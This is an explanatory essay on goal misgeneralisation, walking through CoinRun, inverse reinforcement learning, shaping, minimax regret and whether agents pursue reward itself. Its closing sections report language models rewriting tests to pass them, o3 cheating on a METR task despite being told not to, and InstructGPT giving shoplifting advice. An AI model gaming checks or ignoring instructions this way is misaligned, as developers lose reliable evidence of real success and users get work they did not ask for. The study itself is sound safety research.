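Even a perfectly faithful reward can underdetermine the goal an agent learns. Such a reward ranks all behaviour as the designer does in every situation that could arise, but the agent receives it only in the situations that come up in training. If several goals fit those rewards equally well, the rewards don't determine which one the agent ends up pursuing.

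### A coin that never moves

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. Nothing else earns points. If the designer wants the agent to collect coins, this sparse outcome reward correctly measures success.

In the standard game, the coin always lies at the right end of the level, next to a wall. An agent can therefore earn 10 points in every level by following any of three rules, which are to get the coin, keep going right, or run to the end wall. A training update depends on what the agent saw, what it did and what reward it received. These are the same under all three rules, so training on more levels of the same kind doesn't favour one rule over another. Which rule the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to settle on some solutions rather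 than others that fit equally well.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end but generally ignored the coin.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Unlike a reward-hacking agent, it scores badly on the specified reward. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does not require the agent to desire what it pursues or represent it internally.

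Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out which wrong goal the agent had learned. Their agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to predict reward at the wall, although both had learned from the same rewards.

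The result has been replicated. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents with a different algorithm, and the agents scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. This suggests that they touched it only by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure in a standard agent. By 2025 the coin was a common example, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward.

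Moving the coin during training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and that larger shares helped more. When Shah and colleagues placed it randomly within the last fifth of each level, their agents went for coins anywhere, including where they had never seen one.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

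Researchers had met a version of this problem much earlier, when they tried to work out an agent's reward by watching it. This is inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. Let R be the list of rewards for arriving in each state, P the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and Pₐ the same table if the agent always takes action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

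(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the agent follows the policy from there. The condition therefore means that the agent couldn't do better in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, and so does any average of two rewards that satisfy it. In general, the solutions form a whole region, and watching the agent for longer in the same environment doesn't shrink that region.

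Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for this. Some rewards differ only in scale and zero point. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so there is no need to tell them apart. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x in a maze, which is consistent with a reward at x alone or with rewards at both x and a square y on the way. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding too.

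An experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely provably needs few experiments to measure an agent's reward for each state. She first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until she has found the best and the worst state. Then she offers it a choice between each remaining state and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 1,000 states, finding the best takes about ten rounds, finding the worst another ten, and measuring the rest to within 1 percent of the range about seven. Real experimenters have less freedom. In a simulation on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls, the best estimate from a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 points for some square, when the largest reward was 10.

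Other work also supports using varied environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise proposes several tasks as the remedy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing behaviour for the same reward under two discount factors can help.

In these results, an observer infers a reward from behaviour, whereas in CoinRun an agent learns behaviour from a reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is similar, because in both cases the situations seen so far are consistent with more than one reward or goal. Their 100,000 training levels varied greatly in layout, but the coin was always at the far right, so the levels didn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

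*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited data can fit several different rewards. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those rewards lead to the same answer to the question at hand. For example, rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping have the same optimal policies, so the ambiguity doesn't matter if the question is which policy is optimal.

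Other differences are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either state has the same average as a reward of 0 for the first and 2 for the second. If the environment changes so that the first state follows 90 percent of the time, the averages become 1 and 0.2. A reward for something that never happens can also take any value without affecting behaviour. In the standard game, for example, the designer has set a reward of 10 for touching a coin halfway through a level, but an agent trained there never receives it.

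### Whether frequent rewards would help

A dense reward gives the agent more numbers in each episode. Each number could in principle rule out some goals, but whether it does depends on the rewards and the levels.

Suppose a CoinRun level is 20 steps long and the designer adds a point each time the agent gets further right than it has been before. In training, an agent that pursues the coin and one that just runs right both earn 20 points for moving right and 10 for reaching the coin. The 20 extra rewards all fit both goals.

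This bonus can also make the reward favour ignoring the coin. If the coin lies 5 steps from the start, collecting it earns 5 + 10 = 15 and ends the level, while running past it to the far end earns 20. The designer won't see this while the coin stays at the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often have this fault because they combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. An agent that learns to value going right for its own sake has then learned what the designer rewarded.

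She can avoid this by using potential-based shaping, with bonuses based on the distance to the coin. But in the training levels that distance is always the same as the distance to the right end, so these bonuses don't separate the two goals either.

The shaped reward becomes more informative once a few levels have the coin elsewhere. An agent that runs past the coin then loses a point at each further step. With the success-only reward, it gets nothing and has to touch the coin by chance to learn what it missed. If some levels separate the goals, frequent rewards can therefore help an agent learn more from each of them.

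Langosco and colleagues suggest another way sparse rewards could do harm. An agent may learn a substitute goal because it can achieve that goal more often than the real one. In their Keys and Chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because keys came up more often than rewards did, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. If a designer had responded by adding a lasting reward for keys, it would have reinforced the agent's mistaken goal.

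Frequent rewards don't prevent goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues describe a grid where an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters but earn nothing. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them and learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting the now useless shields when they could have been collecting apples.

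In another example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It gains points for each correct sphere, loses points for each wrong one, and can see its recent rewards. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers swapped in a partner that used a wrong order, the agent still followed it, kept losing points, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

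### How much variety is enough

The shield example is also a fairly clean test of how the variety of training situations affects behavior, because the rewards for apples and monsters stayed the same and only the range of situations changed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which include times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

Even the short episodes contained some evidence against the wrong goal, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But a little evidence may not be enough, because an agent can do nearly as well as possible without learning from it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, the return lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 percent of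 levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so any training method that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce it. If the cheese is always somewhere else after training, this mouse may never find it.

They tested this in three small maze games, varying the share of levels that separated the right goal from the wrong one. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games still pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 percent. In the third game, 1 percent was enough, and in CoinRun it took 2 percent, so there is no general rule about how much variety a task needs. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese randomly within a region around one corner of a maze, and agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

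A designer can also deliberately search for levels that reveal which goal the agent has learned. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so a program that picks levels with high regret will keep picking ones where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to keep its worst-case regret near the minimum can't misgeneralise much within the range of levels the program can choose from.

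Their strongest method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But it calculated the best possible return by solving each maze exactly, which is impossible for most real tasks. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in their version of Keys and Chests. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in unusual levels. A success check has an advantage here, because checking whether the agent touched the coin works wherever the coin is, while a bonus for moving right becomes wrong when the coin moves.

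Training in new situations can help even without new rewards. In *CoinRun*, a second agent continued to learn on levels where the coin was not at the right end. It received no reward information there but still learned to pursue the coin. An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin and the right end are different, but not which one the designer wants. The preference for the coin must therefore have come from assumptions built into the method.

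An agent can also create new situations by becoming more skilled. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for each tree it chopped down in a world where trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time until it learned to leave some standing. It recovered only because it was still training and the trees could grow back, and it never recovered in a version where they couldn't.

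These experiments are good evidence that the right kind of variety matters. They don't directly show that it matters more than frequent rewards, because none of them changed how often rewards came while keeping the situations the same. The closest parallel in language models is the puzzle about eastbound and westbound trains, where renaming the trains removed the shortcuts without making the reward more frequent.

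### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train language models in several stages, and reinforcement learning on checked answers comes late. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how earlier stages affect the goal an agent ends up with. Its agents had to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Of the 108 main agents, 12 had one goal and 96 had a second stage of training with another goal object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

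They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in the rewards determined these choices, because these agents had trained with only one object per maze. The choices were still quite consistent. Brown and Young scored each object from some of an agent's choices and used the scores to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of pairs.

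Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. In a similar test, Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It picked the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more to that agent. Both kinds of agent were trained with a correct reward, but they resolved the ambiguity between shape and colour in opposite ways, so it is risky to predict what one system will learn from what another learned.

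Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for colours and shapes that were no longer rewarded. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond would tend to keep pursuing red things, and its preference for diamonds would be weaker than if the first goal had not been red. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

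Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history. Their method represents the agent by a few numbers for how much it values each feature, and simulates how training would change those numbers. The mazes are far simpler than the tasks language models do. But the finding that early training affects what an agent learns from later rewards fits the Countdown-Code experiment, in which a few examples of cheating changed what two models learned later.

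### Whether agents pursue the reward itself

The goal "get as much reward as possible" also fits every reward in training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against expecting agents to learn this goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. In his example, a reward optimiser would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat pizza without the reward.

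His argument starts from what the reward does in training. In algorithms such as PPO, an action that leads to more reward than expected becomes more likely in similar situations. On this view, the reward shapes the agent's goals by changing the network, but the network doesn't need to represent the reward or aim for it. For example, an agent that earned 10 points by touching a coin becomes more likely to do whatever it did before touching it, such as seeing a coin and moving towards it, or just running right.

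The agent's behavior in the sphere game is consistent with this. The agent had learned to imitate its partner, and it kept doing so even though it could have used the rewards it saw to notice that following the partner was losing it points. One example isn't enough to settle the question, though, and a more capable agent might have made better use of the same information.

The main objection is that the argument covers too few algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note that the argument addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the environment's response. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. If an agent plans by predicting each action's reward and picking the action with the highest, reward plays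 a direct part in its decisions.

Developers train many language models with GRPO and PPO, which are policy gradient methods, so the argument applies to that training. But a language model has also read a lot about tests, scores and reinforcement learning, so it may be able to work out what a checker would accept even if the training algorithm never gives it the reward as an input. Another forum post, *Two notions of a goal*, distinguishes the optimisation that happens during training from the optimisation an agent does when it acts. Policy gradients maximise reward in training, but the choice of algorithm doesn't fully determine whether the trained model also tries to maximise reward when it acts.

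Varying the training levels does little to settle whether an agent learns to pursue the coin or the reward. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right", but as long as the reward is faithful, getting the coin and getting the reward always go together. They would differ only in a level where the reward was wrong, and there training would favour the agent that pursued the reward.

### When the rewarded behaviour is cheating

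A flawed success check creates such levels. If a model passes a test suite by rewriting the tests, the reward is evidence against "write a working program" as a description of what the model should do. It fits "pass the tests by any means", "get a high score", or a narrower goal such as "edit this kind of file". These goals lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks but may lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. A developer who looks only at the rate of cheating in training can't tell which of them the model has learned.

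Language models can generalise in unintended ways without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering, a rule that fitted all ten examples.

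They also discuss a less clear case, in which InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, then done the same with a harmful one. But the people who compared its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward itself was at fault.

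Brown and Young cite several more recent studies, including MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), that found surprising and often worrying behaviour in advanced language models, particularly after training on new objectives. In METR's tests, o3 cheated on one task even when METR asked it not to. It had evidently not learned to follow the user's intention there, but it is unclear whether it was pursuing a score or repeating methods that had worked in training.

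The instructions in training also affect which goals fit the rewards. If the prompt asks for an honest solution and the model earns a reward by cheating, the goal "do what the user asks" no longer fits. If the prompt says that any way of passing the tests is acceptable, the same cheating doesn't violate the instructions, so that goal still fits. The model could instead learn a worse goal, "get a high score", which fits the rewards in both cases. To separate these two goals, the developer would need training tasks where the prompt forbids cheating and the check reliably detects it.
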